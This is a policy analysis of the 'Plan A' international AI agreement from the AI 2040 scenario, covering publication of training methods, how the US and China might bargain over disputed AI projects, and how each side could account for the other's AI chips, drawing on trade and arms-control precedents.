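A better training method is valuable to a company mainly because its competitors lack it. Suppose a method costs $1 billion to develop and earns an extra $300 million a month until rivals copy it. The company makes $200 million if it keeps the method secret for four months and loses $700 million if rivals copy it after one. If it had to publish the method, it would probably not develop it. The AI Futures Project accepts this in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* and calls it "a feature, not a bug", because discoveries cannot be undone.

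That is a consistent answer for governments that want AI research to slow down. But for the same reason, a company would be less willing to spend $1 billion on a method that makes models safer. Governments would have to fund that work or make it a condition of a licence.

Publication might also speed up research. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic points out that Google gave away the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's success, and that most technical progress in the past two centuries has come from people sharing what they found. Under Plan A, researchers would have less money to gain from a discovery but far more published work to build on. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Besides weakening incentives, the plan would have governments directly limit how fast companies could improve their methods, and most of the slowdown would have to come from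 those limits.

For the United States, publication would mean giving up its lead in training methods. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would be a serious concession to China and one reason to think China might accept the deal. In return, the agreement in the scenario preserves the American advantage in compute. Letting other countries catch up is a deliberate part of the plan, which has broad diffusion as a principle. This will not reassure American officials who want the United States to keep the best AI systems for itself.

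Companies would resist as well. A commenter on the reply to Krier, though mostly persuaded by Plan A, thinks AI companies would use their influence to obstruct the rules or cheat on them. The project replies that the rest of Plan A could work without full publication. The plan could then survive political opposition over trade secrets, but it would lose the benefits that only full publication would bring.

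#### Methods that reach outsiders

Published methods would also reach governments and groups outside the agreement. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* offers rough guesses at how much progress in training methods would leak: about 67% with full publication, 47% with filtered transparency, and 14% if researchers and auditors lived on site and could not leave or send messages out. Its authors say they are not security experts. The figure for filtered transparency is high because researchers who go home at night take ideas with them.

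Improvements in training methods multiply, so the gap between 67% and 47% matters more than it may appear. If these improvements make training 100 times cheaper over the life of the agreement, and the percentages are shares of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, an outsider's training would become about 22 times cheaper with full publication, 9 times with filtered transparency, and 2 times with the sealed site. The estimates leave out timing. A method that leaks after two years is much less useful to an outsider, including a hidden project inside a member country, than one that appears the same day.

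The plan's main protection is to stop companies from discovering dangerous methods, and outsiders would also need a great many chips to use most of the published ones. The critic in the *AI 2040* discussion worries that someone will discover a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI system could run on modest hardware, and neither protection would help much against that. The critic would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and punish anyone who spread it. Chinese officials would also work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would damage public debate about whether AI systems were safe. He was open to them if the political will appeared and somebody found a way to limit the harm.

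Keeping the efficient method secret would also have a weakness, another participant pointed out, because once both governments knew it, each could run it without the other noticing. It would still be better for two governments to have the method than for everyone to have it, so this objection to publishing everything still holds. The agreement could allow officials to hold back an exceptional discovery, but the gap in what was published might reveal that there was one. In 1940 American physicists began withholding their papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A gap would be even easier to notice in a system that normally published everything.

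#### Military and ambiguous research

The transparency plan covers all frontier AI projects, presumably including military ones. But if a defence ministry published how it trained a model to choose targets, it would show its enemies how to fool the model. Yet exempting military training would leave the same gap as certifying only civilian regulators.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem under New START, the last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape. Counting was enough because the treaty limited the number of warheads, but an inspector of military AI would need to see the training method. Members might let foreign inspectors see military AI training in confidence and allow complete secrecy only for projects that used very little compute. Armed forces would still dislike this, and military training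 is probably the hardest part of AI development to open to inspection.

Publication could also discourage companies from running some tests. According to the transparency plan itself, a company might avoid tests that could make its models look bad if it could not keep the results private. Regulators could reduce the problem by making the most important tests compulsory, but they cannot require a test that nobody outside the company has thought of. Companies may answer questions about their testing more frankly if inspectors keep the answers confidential.

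Experts can read the same records and disagree about what they show. If a company's logs show that it has trained a model to work for longer without human help, one expert might see an ordinary product improvement and another might see a step towards automating AI research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to detect a missile launch and knowing that the other can too. Deterrence would work much less well if the only sign of a launch were an agreement among a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing, which is roughly the position of governments watching AI research.

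More access would settle some of these disputes, because the experts could run the same experiment on the same model. It would also let two governments argue from the same records, whereas an accusation based on spying is easy to deny and hard to discuss without exposing the source. But a test of today's model may not show what its successor will do, and each government could probably find a qualified expert to support its preferred interpretation.

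## How would countries settle which AI projects are acceptable?

Governments would settle serious disputes by bargaining over one project at a time. The fullest example in *AI 2040* begins in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning. Most models today stop learning when their training ends, but a model with continual learning would keep learning while customers use it, from fairly small amounts of data.

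A model that keeps learning after release would be very valuable, but it would undermine the usual way of showing that a model is safe. A safety case relies on tests run before release, which reveal little about skills the model picks up afterwards. A model that could not plan a cyberattack in March might have learned how by June, just from helping customers secure their networks. The learning method would also help any covert project, which could copy it and use it on hidden chips.

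Because the company has to publish its research, other companies and nonprofits soon notice the result and argue about it in public. Chinese regulators think the work can continue, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the American president, who phones Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban the work on condition that the United States bans it too.

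In August 2026, Kokotajlo described a similar dispute to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. In it, outsiders see from a company's records that it is working on neuralese, machine reasoning that people cannot read, and they debate whether to stop the work before it invalidates existing safety cases. Kokotajlo also expects governments to add rules as new problems appear. For example, he told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China could later agree not to train AI systems to be extremely persuasive, or could make them refuse to work on political advertisements.

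The scenario does not specify what the two presidents threaten each other with. A real government would probably start with the tools it uses in other disputes. It could offer to share safety research or to stop a project of its own. If that failed, it could impose tariffs, withhold supplies or keep the company's products out of its market. Governments can do all of this today, but under the agreement they would learn about a project early enough to object and could check whether the other side had stopped it.

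The scenario predicts that this process would ban any training practice that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. A project would therefore be less likely to go ahead the more it frightened other powers.

### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are invented. A host country expects to gain from an AI project, and another country, the objector, expects to lose 200 from it. That loss could be a 2% chance of losing 10,000 in a disaster. Under the harshest tariffs the objector could impose, the host would lose 60 and the objector 20, and the tariffs would last as long as the project did. Either country can also trigger the destruction of compute, in which case each would lose 1,000. Each government considers only its own gains and losses, and knows the other's.

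If the project is worth 50 to the host, the threat of tariffs stops it, because the host would lose 60 from the tariffs. The host has good reason to believe the threat, since the objector would rather lose 20 than 200.

A project worth 100 to the host goes ahead, because the host would still be 40 better off after the tariffs. The objector loses 200, twice what the project is worth to the host, and imposing the tariffs anyway would only add 20 to that loss. Destroying compute would stop the project, but the objector would lose 1,000 to avoid losing 200. On these numbers, destruction would be worth considering only if the objector put the chance of disaster above 10%, and even then the host might not believe a threat to carry it out.

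The objector could instead compensate the host for stopping. The host needs at least 100 and the objector would give up to 200, so any amount in between leaves both better off. The compensation could be money, chips, market access or a concession on another project.

| Value to the host | Expected loss abroad | Cost of tariffs to the host | What happens | Effect on all countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
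| 50 | 200 | 60 | The project stops | Avoids a net loss of 150 |
| 100 | 200 | 60 | It goes ahead unless the objector pays | Net loss of 100 if it goes ahead |
| 100 | 200 in each of two countries | 120 | It stops if both threaten tariffs | Avoids a net loss of 300 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | It stops unless the host pays | Gives up a net gain of 10 if it stops |

If a second country also feared the project worth 100, that would be enough to stop it, so the most widely feared projects would be the least likely to go ahead. But a country's fear matters only if it has some power over the host. The host could ignore a small country whose tariffs would cost it only 2, even if that country expected to lose an enormous amount from the project.

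Bargaining can also stop a project that would do more good than harm. In the last row, the objector spends 20 on tariffs to avoid losing 40 and ignores the host's gain of 50. The host could keep the project by paying the objector between 40 and 50 to drop its objection.

Paying countries to stop dangerous work may encourage them to start it. Under a United Nations scheme for cutting emissions, factories in China and India earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas created as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were so valuable that some factories seem to have produced extra gas just to destroy it, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. A government could likewise begin an alarming AI project mainly to be paid for cancelling it.

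The deal that Xi accepts in the scenario avoids this problem because each side gives up the same thing. Suppose both countries could use continual learning, and each would gain 100 from its own use and lose 200 from the other's. If both went ahead, each would end up 100 worse off than if neither did, so both should prefer a ban that covers them equally. Research transparency would make such cases common, because a country that objected to a method could soon copy it. A deal would be harder if one country had most of the chips and so had much more to gain from the method.

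### When governments disagree about the risk

In the scenario, Chinese and American regulators see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose China expects to gain 100 from its own project, but each country would lose 10,000 in a disaster. American experts put the probability of a disaster at 2%, while Chinese experts put it at 0.1%. By the Chinese estimate, China's expected loss is only 10, so it wants to continue. If it accepted the American estimate, its expected loss would be 200, and it would stop without any threat. It would do the same at any estimate above 1%, because the expected loss would exceed the gain.

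Some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, would also harm the country hosting the project, so evidence of them could persuade that country even when tariffs don't. This is probably the best reason to combine bargaining with research transparency.

Governments that still disagreed could reach a deal as long as each believed the other was sincere. China might think American fears were exaggerated and still accept 150 to stop. But it might also suspect that the United States was calling a method dangerous only because it was taking customers from American companies. If Chinese officials thought the United States really expected to lose only 10 from a project, they would assume it was bluffing about tariffs that would cost it 20, and they would go ahead even if the project was worth 50 to China. If the United States was sincere, it would impose the tariffs, which would hurt both countries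 until China gave in.

Each side would also have reasons to mislead the other. A country objecting to a project could exaggerate its fears to make its threats more believable, and the country hosting it could exaggerate the project's value to demand more in return for stopping.

Better evidence would help less if what endangered one country gave the other an advantage. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two countries can share an interest without having a bargain that both have reason to keep. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should keep the technological lead, who sets the limits on AI capabilities and who gets the gains after a slowdown. Friedman complains that Plan A avoids this problem by giving China much of what would attract it to an agreement.

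Suppose new tests show that continual learning would greatly strengthen the Chinese military. China's expected gain rises from 100 to 400, and the American loss rises from 200 to 500. Tariffs costing China 60 would do little to deter it, and the United States would have to pay at least 400 to stop the project. If China's gain equaled the American loss, no payment would leave both countries better off.

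Many disputes would be less dramatic than this. One participant in the online discussion of the scenario imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use. India's lenient regulator has approved the work, but some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter in a way that standard tests do not show. They email an American agency that is already handling complaints about bias in a European model and the persuasiveness of a Brazilian one. The agency is also defending American companies against complaints from China and India. Presidents could not phone one another about every such case, so officials would need a way to decide which ones mattered.

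### The missing procedure

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a strong case against leaving so much to bargaining. Agreements between parties that deal as equals usually prevent the stronger one from imposing certain outcomes. A contract, for example, can set the penalty for a late delivery so that the richer company cannot choose it alone. The paper argues that because Plan A sets no such limits, transparency would do little more than give governments better information for using their power against one another.

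The critic also sees little reason to expect the strongest bargainers to make wise decisions. In the scenario, the member countries keep publicly released AI systems bad at AI research, apply verification to robots and pause development when AI becomes too capable. The critic cannot tell whether the writers predict these decisions or merely hope for them. The writers distrust the incentives of competing AI companies, but they have not described the international institution, so nobody can examine its incentives.

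Governments would probably notice the same gap before signing. They would be giving their greatest rival the power to wreck a growing part of their economy, so they would want to know how the two sides would settle a dispute before either used that power. The critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" A leader who signed would be accepting a definite danger from a foreign government to reduce a vaguer danger from AI.

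The critic doubts that the gap would be easy to fill, because a procedure that suited either the United States or China would tend not to suit the other. If those two were the only members, they would have no way to break a tie. If other countries could vote, the United States and China would both have to let those countries decide the most important disputes.

Kokotajlo had deliberately left the structure loose and invited better ideas. He replied that even this version would be a significant improvement on the present, and that he did not see why the critic disagreed. Governments already threaten and bargain with one another, and under Plan A they would at least know what the other side was building. He told 80,000 Hours that any success would probably involve a lot of improvisation.

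The critic replied that the lack of structure would make governments less willing to sign. Kokotajlo's comparison doesn't answer this objection, because an agreement can improve on the present only if governments adopt it. Governments would have less to fear from an agreement that didn't require destroying compute. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without destroying compute, though at greater risk.

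Cold War arms control lends some support to Kokotajlo's view. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and set up a commission to discuss complaints. The commission had no judge, and neither side could be outvoted. In 1983 the Americans discovered a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

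So rival governments will sometimes sign a security agreement that gives no one the final say in disputes. But in the radar dispute, the two governments were arguing about whether one of them had obeyed a treaty that already specified where such radars could go. In the continual-learning dispute, governments would have to decide what the rule should be.

### What trade disputes can teach

The critic mentions the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose procedures are supposed to produce different results than a simple contest of power would. A WTO member that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first hold talks with it. If the talks fail, usually after 60 days, it can ask for a panel of independent experts to rule on the complaint. Until 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. A ruling took effect unless every member, including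 the winner, agreed to reject it.

If the loser still did not comply, arbitrators could estimate how much harm it was causing, and the winner could impose tariffs of about that size. Because the WTO does not give orders to companies or collect fines, a decentralised AI agreement could copy this system without creating a global authority.

In principle, tariffs limited to the harm done would correct both mistakes in the numerical example. A project worth 50 to its host that did harm of 40 to another country would go ahead, because the tariffs could cost the host no more than 40. A project worth 100 that did harm of 200 would stop if the objector, perhaps with help from other members, could impose tariffs costing the host more than 100. But arbitrators would first have to estimate the harm, which is 200 on the American estimate of the risk from continual learning and 10 on the Chinese estimate.

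WTO procedures have sometimes restrained even the United States. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union was preparing to retaliate with tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December. The threat of retaliation probably mattered as much as the ruling, but the ruling made that threat lawful and harder to dismiss as an attack on American trade.

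A dispute over beef is closer to the AI problem because the two sides disagreed about a risk. The European Union bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States considers safe. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban even after the United States imposed tariffs in 1999 on about $117 million of European goods a year. The two sides settled in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef in return for relief from the tariffs.

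The procedure kept this dispute from growing into a wider trade war, but it did not persuade the EU to accept the beef. A panel's ruling that a foreign AI project was safe would be even less likely to persuade a government that feared the project might kill its citizens.

Procedures also don't make small countries as powerful as large ones. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators put its losses at $21 million a year. But a country of about 90,000 people could hardly hurt the American economy with tariffs, and the dispute continued for more than a decade afterwards.

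The WTO system has also depended on the cooperation of its most powerful member. American governments complained that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations that members had never accepted, and from 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments to it. By the end of 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needs three. The body now has no judges, so a country that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it.

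In December 2022 a WTO panel upheld a Chinese complaint about later American steel tariffs, which the United States had justified on national security grounds. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its security needs, and appealed. The EU, China and some other members have set up a substitute appeals system, but the United States has not joined it.

An AI agreement could prevent this kind of sabotage by filling vacancies automatically from a list agreed in advance, but it could not stop a powerful member from ignoring a ruling. Nearly all of the most serious AI disputes would involve national security, where governments are least willing to let outsiders decide.

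WTO cases are also too slow for AI. The official timetable allows about 15 months for a case with an appeal, and many cases have taken much longer. The accused country can usually continue the disputed practice during the case and owes nothing for harm done before the ruling. That may be tolerable in a dispute over steel tariffs, but an AI system could cause irreversible damage before the judges ruled.

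### Procedures that governments could add

#### Agreed red lines

Governments could avoid some disputes by listing forbidden practices in advance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines written limits on AI development with a common body that can authorise work. A decentralised agreement could adopt written limits but leave each country to enforce them. These limits would have to refer to something inspectors can measure. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that directly.

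A red line for continual learning might require companies to retest any model whose weights had changed since its last safety tests. Inspectors could check this, but a company might leave the weights unchanged and let the model keep written notes about what it had learned. The rule would then not cover much of what worried the Americans. A reader commenting in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, warns that software progress is less predictable than hardware progress and hard to govern, and gives continual learning as an example. Governments would have to keep revising their red lines, which could reopen negotiations each time.

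Countries can argue for years even over a limit that is a simple number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, but scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from distant seismic readings. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

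#### Technical panels

A technical panel could run similar joint tests on an AI system. Suppose the United States, China and a group of neutral countries each appoint three experts. The experts let 100 copies of a Chinese model do ordinary work and learn from it for two weeks, then repeat the safety tests that the model passed beforehand. If many copies now fail, China will find it harder to claim that the earlier testing was enough.

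Such a panel would work best with a narrow question, such as whether the model had acquired dangerous skills. It could not decide how much risk was worth taking for a given economic gain. Its members might also follow their governments' instructions, so a vote would be much stronger evidence if American experts sided with China, or Chinese experts with the United States, than if everyone supported their own country.

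#### A pause during the complaint

The experts would need time, so the agreement could require the company to pause the disputed work for, say, 60 days. If the project's value would arrive evenly over a year, the host would lose about 16% of it, which is a small loss if the experts might discover a serious danger. But a host in a race might fear that a competitor would overtake it during the pause, so the pause should cover similar work in every member country.

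An international court has ordered a pause of this sort without first settling the science. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan's experimental fishing threatened the stock of southern bluefin tuna, which Japan disputed. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told all three countries not to conduct experimental fishing outside their agreed quotas while arbitration was pending. A year later, the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

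Governments could abuse pauses to delay a competitor. Six successive complaints could hold up a project for almost a year. The agreement might therefore limit each country to a few complaints a year, or make the complaining country compensate the host if the panel found no good reason for concern. But if the compensation were too high, poorer countries would be afraid to complain about real dangers.

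#### Arbitration

Arbitrators would be useful for questions of money. If two governments agreed that a project should stop but could not agree where between 100 and 200 to set the price, an arbitrator could choose 150 and save them weeks of haggling. Arbitrators could also decide how much a country owed for an unjustified pause.

Arbitrators would have much less authority over a project that might change the balance of military power. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and the United States rejected the ruling. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against many of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the decision null and void. Neither government is likely to let an arbitrator decide whether its most important AI project can continue.

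#### Weighted votes

Voting could replace vague bargaining power with a definite number of votes. Suppose the United States and China have 40 votes each and all other members share 20. When the two large powers disagree, whichever wins more than half of the remaining votes gets its way. Smaller countries would gain some influence by breaking ties, but the critic doubts that either large power would give them that role.

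The United States and China could instead each demand a veto, over either bans or approvals. If a project may continue unless both governments vote to ban it, the less worried government always gets its way. Requiring both to approve a project would let the more worried government decide, and would also let a country that is falling behind block its rival's best work.

Members could use different rules for different kinds of research. They might require both governments' approval for a short list of especially dangerous methods, and allow everything else unless both agreed to ban it. Continual learning, for example, would then be allowed by default unless it was on the list. To cover surprises, the agreement could allow a temporary pause for unlisted methods, but it would have to specify whether the company could resume work if the two governments were still deadlocked when the pause ended.

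## How could each side account for the other's chips?

Research transparency would show governments what goes on in declared data centres, but a country could break the agreement in an undeclared one. Members would therefore try to account for one another's chips.

Companies would declare the chips they own, and governments would check the declarations against production and sales records. The companies would then move their chips to declared data centres. Inspectors would watch the chip factories, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would bring the factories under control first, presumably so that the stock does not grow while inspectors are still counting it.

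### Declarations and records

A useful declaration would list the type, serial number, owner and location of every AI chip. New START is a good precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year, gave each missile its own identification number and told each other when they moved one. But each side had only hundreds of long-range missiles, whereas an AI agreement would cover millions of chips.

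Inspectors would compare the list with records the declaring government did not write. Because chips differ in power, inspectors would count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If chipmakers had delivered 10 million H100-equivalents to a country's companies and the declaration listed 9.7 million, the government would have to explain the missing 300,000. It might show that some chips had broken and companies had resold others abroad.

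A comparison like this has already exposed a gap at one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count could not show where the other 50,000 had gone. The US government has since opened a criminal investigation, though its announcement included no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

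Nuclear inspectors faced a more hostile country in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical tests suggested that it had extracted plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had caught a false declaration, but they did not know how much plutonium it left out.

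Sales records would be least reliable for chips that a country makes for itself. The United States can ask Nvidia and TSMC where American-designed chips went, but Huawei and SMIC are Chinese companies, and their government could tell them what to write. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, claims without giving a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If these figures are roughly right, American inspectors would increasingly need to check production in Chinese factories.

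### Declared data centres

Most AI chips could stay where they are, because they are already in large data centres that companies could declare and open to inspection. Companies would have to move the chips in smaller sites. No country has ever moved its computing hardware under a rival's supervision, but the work itself would be ordinary for companies that routinely install and replace servers.

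Inspectors would then have to make sure that the chips were not moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. Inspectors could count the chips in person and install security cameras, which they could start immediately if the host country let them in. Or the chips could report their own locations, which would be less intrusive but would require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one.

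A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted computer at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the computer. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, but another device could answer in its place if somebody extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on this method.

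The agreement would also need to set the size above which a site must be declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty that would halt dangerous AI development. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. That would bring many universities and start-ups under inspection. A higher limit would spare them, but Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might together carry out a large training run. Thirty such groups would hold 150,000 chips, which under a limit of 16 would have to be spread over more than 9,000 places.

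Phones and laptops could probably stay outside the system. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest training run so far on scattered chips used specialised AI chips and reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

### Watching the factories

Cold War inspectors monitored missile factories in much the same way. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk kept assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the banned SS-20's. So the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live near the factory and watch its gates around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

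Neither team could go inside the factory it was watching. The inspectors checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and the Americans at Votkinsk had an X-ray machine for looking inside the missile canisters. The two governments quarrelled in 1990 over how to operate the machine, but the monitoring continued for the full 13 years the treaty allowed, including after the Soviet Union dissolved.

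Hundreds of AI chips would fit in a suitcase, whereas a missile needs a railway wagon, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to do more than watch for large vehicles. They would probably need to go inside and count the silicon wafers that enter production, the finished chips and the faulty ones. Some chips on every wafer fail, and the proportion varies. If inspectors were unsure of that proportion by one percentage point, they could not account for 100,000 chips in a year's output of 10 million.

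Even an honest operator can lose track of material. In 2003 Japan admitted that a plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, around 3% of the total and enough for some 25 bombs. Officials later attributed most of the gap to measurement errors, waste and radioactive decay. Chips should be easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, because manufacturers can give each one a serial number.

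Some of the paperwork already exists. Astral Codex Ten describes American rules, issued in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and have an independent laboratory confirm their chips' performance. Resident foreign inspectors would be new to the industry and awkward to introduce in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan's government might not want Chinese officials living beside its most valuable factories. Inspectors from a neutral country might be easier to accept.

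### Looking for undeclared sites

Plan A's supporters expect to trace at least 98.5% of a rival's existing chips. Astral Codex Ten attributes the figure to the AI Futures Project, which bases it on the visibility of large data centres and on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nobody has tried such a search, and the figure is a forecast by the people who propose the plan. Kokotajlo's estimate that about 1% of useful compute lies outside large data centres measures something different, because most of that compute belongs to people who are not hiding it.

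If a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 150,000. At $40,000 each, the price Astral Codex Ten gives for an H100, they would cost $6 billion. With cooling, that many H100s would use around 200 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city, though newer chips might need only half that power for the same compute.

Investigators could look for secret data centres by comparing electricity supply with the needs of known customers, and by checking satellite images for new buildings, power lines and waste heat. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their arms treaties from the 1970s, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A 200-megawatt site would be fairly conspicuous, but one with 5,000 chips would use only about 7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track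 chips from the time they are made than hope to spot secret data centres.

Public information would not be enough to account for the other side's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, even though it includes only fairly large systems. Governments would have much better sources, but their record of detecting secret programmes is mixed. Western intelligence agencies discovered Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before it began operating, and their governments exposed it in 2009. But the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees for well over a decade after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The West learned how big it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

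Insiders may therefore be as useful as satellites. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), and an agreement could offer similar rewards and protection to people who report hidden data centres. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues would also allow challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspected site in another at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members this right since 1997, but none has used it. Governments may fear being wrong in public or facing the same demand in return.

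### Would a covert project fall behind?

Defenders of Plan A accept that some chips would stay hidden, but argue that a covert project would be too small to matter. If a covert project had 150,000 H100-equivalents and the declared data centres used half of the other 9.85 million for research, the declared data centres would have about 33 times as much research compute. The imbalance is even greater in *AI 2040*, where about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are hidden.

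The AI Futures Project calculated that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, according to Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such a project would not be much of a threat within a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades.

These estimates depend on how much slower research becomes with less compute. The table also uses two invented numbers: six months for the declared data centres to produce an intelligence explosion if they ran without restrictions, and a 20% chance each year that other countries discover the covert project.

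| How much compute a project must lose before its research runs at half speed | Time the covert project needs | Chance that others discover it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 16 years | 97% |
| Three quarters | 2.9 years | 47% |
| Fifteen sixteenths | 1.2 years | 23% |

An estimate of more than a decade is plausible only if research depends heavily on compute. Researchers do not know whether that would still be true once AI systems were doing most of the research, because clever ideas might then make up for a shortage of chips.

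The open projects would also be obeying limits that the covert project ignored, so their larger supply of chips might not keep them ahead. The other members would be safe only if they found the covert project, or learned how to build stronger systems safely, before it succeeded.

Published research would help the covert project catch up. In the earlier example, full publication cut the compute an outsider needed for the same training by a factor of about 22 over the life of the agreement. With that reduction, 150,000 H100-equivalents could eventually do as much training as 3.3 million could have done at the start. This is why Plan A prefers that AI improve through more chips rather than better methods. A covert project can copy a method, but it cannot easily get more chips if factory monitoring works. If the declared stock doubled every year for four years, the hidden chips' share of the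 total would fall from 1.5% to about 0.1%.

Kokotajlo also argues, in reply to those who think a small cluster would be enough, that if a covert project with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably get there within a few months in an unregulated race. Rapid progress on small clusters would therefore be a reason to fear the race even more.

He is right that anyone pessimistic about covert projects should also be alarmed by the race. But his reply does not show that an agreement would be stable. In the bottom row of the table, a country that cheats needs only about 14 months and will probably not be caught. A government that believed this might prefer to race, especially if it expected to win. A complete halt would make this problem worse, because a hidden project could pull ahead while the open projects were stopped.

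### Smuggled chips

A government that wants to declare every chip in its country may be unable to find them all. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling these chips has become a large business. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

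Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, its researchers added up the chips in court cases and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each seemed to sell. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, were reassuringly close. But the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and they considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

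Other estimates are broadly similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's count for those two years is 466,000 chips. Its figure in H100-equivalents is higher because many of the smuggled chips were newer and more powerful than the H100.

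If China had joined an agreement at the end of 2025 without being able to trace any of these chips, it could have accounted for only about two thirds of its compute, far below the 98.5% that Plan A's supporters expect. The untraced share would shrink as China acquired more chips. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025 and China's stock had doubled every seven months, as the world's does, that share would have fallen to 1.5% in about two and a half years. But smuggling has probably continued, and export controls are meant to stop China's stock from growing that fast.

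Kokotajlo thinks untraced chips could ruin an agreement that both governments sincerely wanted. China would say it had no idea where the chips were, and the United States would suspect that they were in a secret project. He told 80,000 Hours that, for a deal, it matters more that Beijing knows where China's chips are than that Washington does.

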